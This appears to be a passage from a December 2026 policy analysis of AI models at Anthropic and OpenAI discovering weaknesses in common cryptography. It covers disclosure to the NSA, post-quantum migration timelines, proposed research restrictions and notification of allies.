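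In the most specific public analysis, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the NSA's new advice with its standing recommendations and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, though RSA and larger curves might still do as a stopgap. The security expert Bruce Schneier separately reported hearing from a reliable source that someone had broken P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports Schneier's warning that cryptographers use the word "broken" differently from most people.

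The best publicly known general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. A machine that performed 10^18 steps a second would need about ten trillion years to complete it. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone discovered an attack that took 2^100 steps, although the same machine would still need some 40,000 years. An attack that took 2^80 steps would need two weeks. An outsider who hears only that a curve is "broken" cannot tell whether the attack takes 2^100 steps or 2^80, or how much further work would reduce the first number to the second.

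It is also unclear how the reports reached the government. VandeHei names the NSA and CAISI as recipients, while the joint statement mentions only "the US government". The companies may have used their testing agreements with CAISI or contacted officials they knew. No public information connects the reports to Gold Eagle, which would have been poorly suited to them because the mathematics has no maintainer to patch it.

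Outsiders also cannot check how promptly the companies reported the weaknesses, or how long the government waited before warning the public, because the dates are missing. Anthropic could post cryptographic fingerprints of these findings, as it does for ordinary software flaws, without revealing the attack.

### A repair that exists but takes years to install

An embargo normally gives a supplier time to write a patch. In this case NIST had published the replacement algorithms before the companies reported the weaknesses, so almost all of the remaining delay comes from installing them. A website cannot protect a connection with ML-KEM until the visitor's browser also supports it. A company that wants to replace its signatures has to update every device that checks them, and some devices have the old algorithm fixed in their hardware. Many organisations have no list of where they use cryptography,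 so they have to start by making one.

Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. They had expected the move to take several more years. Both companies have skilled engineers and know exactly how serious the weaknesses are. Hospitals and makers of payment terminals have neither advantage and will probably take longer.

Secrecy is unlikely to last that long if other people can find the same weaknesses. Under the rediscovery formula used earlier, at a rate of r = 0.15 a year, there is about a 7 per cent chance that someone else finds a given weakness within six months and a 36 per cent chance within three years. At r = 2, the chances are 63 per cent and more than 99 per cent. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests a high rate, but they have not said whether they found the same ones.

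Waiting is especially harmful for secrets that must last. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA press release warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a clinic needs its records to stay secret for ten years, and attackers will be able to break its encryption in 12. Only records sent within the next two years will stay secret long enough. If the clinic takes five years to switch, it exposes three years of records to anyone who has been collecting them. If attackers can break the encryption in six years instead, the records sent over the past four years are already exposed, and no new algorithm can protect them.

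Signatures are different because attackers gain little from recording old ones. The danger begins when someone can forge a new signature and pass off malware as a genuine update. Organisations had therefore tended to put off replacing signatures, but Valsorda now thinks this is urgent too.

Officials could tell people to hurry while saying there was no immediate threat because a repair that takes years has to start years before the attack. But the people who must pay for it need a reason to put it ahead of other work, and being asked to trust officials is a weak reason. Soghoian worries about the opposite reaction, a panicked upgrade without the years of planning and testing that preceded the year 2000. Rushed changes can take down important systems.

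Officials can try to solve the problem by publishing which algorithms to replace first and keeping the attack itself secret, but the advice still hints at what the attack is. Valsorda needed less than a day to work out a likely target from the NSA's advice, and foreign intelligence agencies can presumably do the same. Knowing that an attack exists, and roughly where, makes it easier to find. The NSA may have judged this risk acceptable because nobody could follow advice vague enough to reveal nothing.

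### Whether to slow the research

Replacing the old algorithms deals with the weaknesses that the companies have already found, but it doesn't limit their models' ability to find more, which is dangerous in itself. The reported pause concerns this ability, as do the extra safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are adding to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

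According to Geo News, the NSA is considering rules that would require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit what commercial users can do, and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. It has shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for secret work it commissions, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

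There is a reasonable case for some restriction. A stolen attack on a common algorithm could threaten a large share of the world's computers, and victims could not quickly patch them. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, which the companies protect with their own security. Pausing would at least stop their collection of attacks from growing while they improved that security. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the principle, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying that the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

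Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues for careful disclosure without slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others will find the weaknesses anyway, stopping the research at American companies mainly deprives defenders of a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument in their joint statement. They have an obvious interest in it, but they also withheld their methods, which is consistent with Goldwasser's call for care.

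Cryptographers also decide which algorithms to trust by seeing which ones withstand attacks. In July Anthropic published an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and an improved attack on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither attack affected any system in use. Finding the fault in HAWK then was much less disruptive than finding it after millions of devices had adopted the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the middle of a move to new algorithms was the best possible time for AI to become good at code-breaking. A pause would therefore also slow the testing of the replacements.

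A pause helps if an adversary can get the attack only by stealing it from an American company, but it gives an adversary that can find the attack by itself time to catch up. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If Chinese researchers kept working, a 90-day lead would shrink by about two thirds in two months. But those estimates are for models in general, and American companies can keep improving their models while pausing their work on cryptography.

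Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that others inside and outside the industry agree that controls would harm national security. The United States tried in the 1990s to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs and eventually failed. Those controls covered programs that people wanted to distribute widely, whereas the companies already want to keep these attacks secret, so the precedent is inexact. It is more relevant to the proposed clearances, which would also cover people and ideas.

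A narrower policy could limit who sees a working attack but let researchers with or without security clearances keep looking for weaknesses, especially in the new standards. The companies would have to protect the results much better than they protect ordinary research, but that might be less of a burden than stopping the research.

### The NSA as defender and code-breaker

The NSA protects the government's secrets and breaks other countries' codes, so a weakness in a common algorithm is both a danger to government networks and a possible tool for the agency. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. That is a good reason to tell the NSA early, but not to tell only the NSA.

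So far the agency's public conduct looks mostly defensive. It warned people to stop using the affected cryptography and, as even Soghoian acknowledges, gave out more useful technical information than anyone else. An agency that cared only about keeping its access would have had little reason to do either. But the weaknesses still have some intelligence value after the warning, because new algorithms cannot protect messages already recorded and many organisations will use the old algorithms for years.

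Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Whitehouse told journalists that the discovery was new, which is some evidence that the NSA did not know. But the NSA might not have told even a close ally about a weakness it was exploiting. Agencies could have used the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh secrecy against disclosure, though nothing public shows that they did.

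The proposed "first look" would make this conflict worse. During that period, a company would have told the NSA about a weakness but not the people responsible for replacing the algorithm. Reporting to NIST's cryptographers at the same time would avoid that. NIST may already have had access to these findings through CAISI, but its statement addressed only the research that Anthropic had reported and, as Soghoian read it, did not mention the private disclosures. NIST did promise to retire the older standards faster.

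It is also unclear how freely the companies could refuse a request to stop a line of research. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its next product may find it hard to refuse.

### Who heard about it outside the United States

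Martin reports that Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The details are not public and may never be. Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was valid but would not identify the algorithms, and said the NSA should answer questions about who made it. The prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). On 3 December the NCSC also advised organisations, in *Cryptographic agility* (2026), to keep pace with cryptography that was changing faster than usual.

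There appears to be no public record of which other governments the United States told. Banks and hospitals elsewhere use the same algorithms, and their governments may have had to rely on the NSA's published advice. Sharing the attack with every country would be reckless, since some would use it. A list of algorithms to replace, in order of urgency, would be much safer to share and would give foreign banks most of what they need.

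Soghoian understands that the academic cryptographers who know about the findings have promised not to discuss them and could lose access if they did. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own research. Foreign specialists at American AI companies could face the same problem, and the companies would have to seek exemptions or give the research to American staff.

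### The National Cyber Director's unpublished framework

The government may have been preparing rules for this kind of report. In late June 2026 *Policy Pulse* wrote that the Office of the National Cyber Director was building a framework for disclosing sensitive, AI-generated findings that could be used for both defence and attack. The framework was separate from Gold Eagle. As of 8 December the office does not appear to have published it or announced that it is finished.

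The framework could exist in secret, as the separate one for evaluating AI models does (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Or it may have stalled, since the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, left in November. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was expected to take over temporarily.

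The office still signed the 2 December warning, so it had some part in deciding what to tell the public. Officials have not said that they followed a written procedure. A useful procedure would specify which civilian experts receive a report alongside the NSA, which allies hear of it and when, and how long the government may wait before naming the algorithms that people need to replace.
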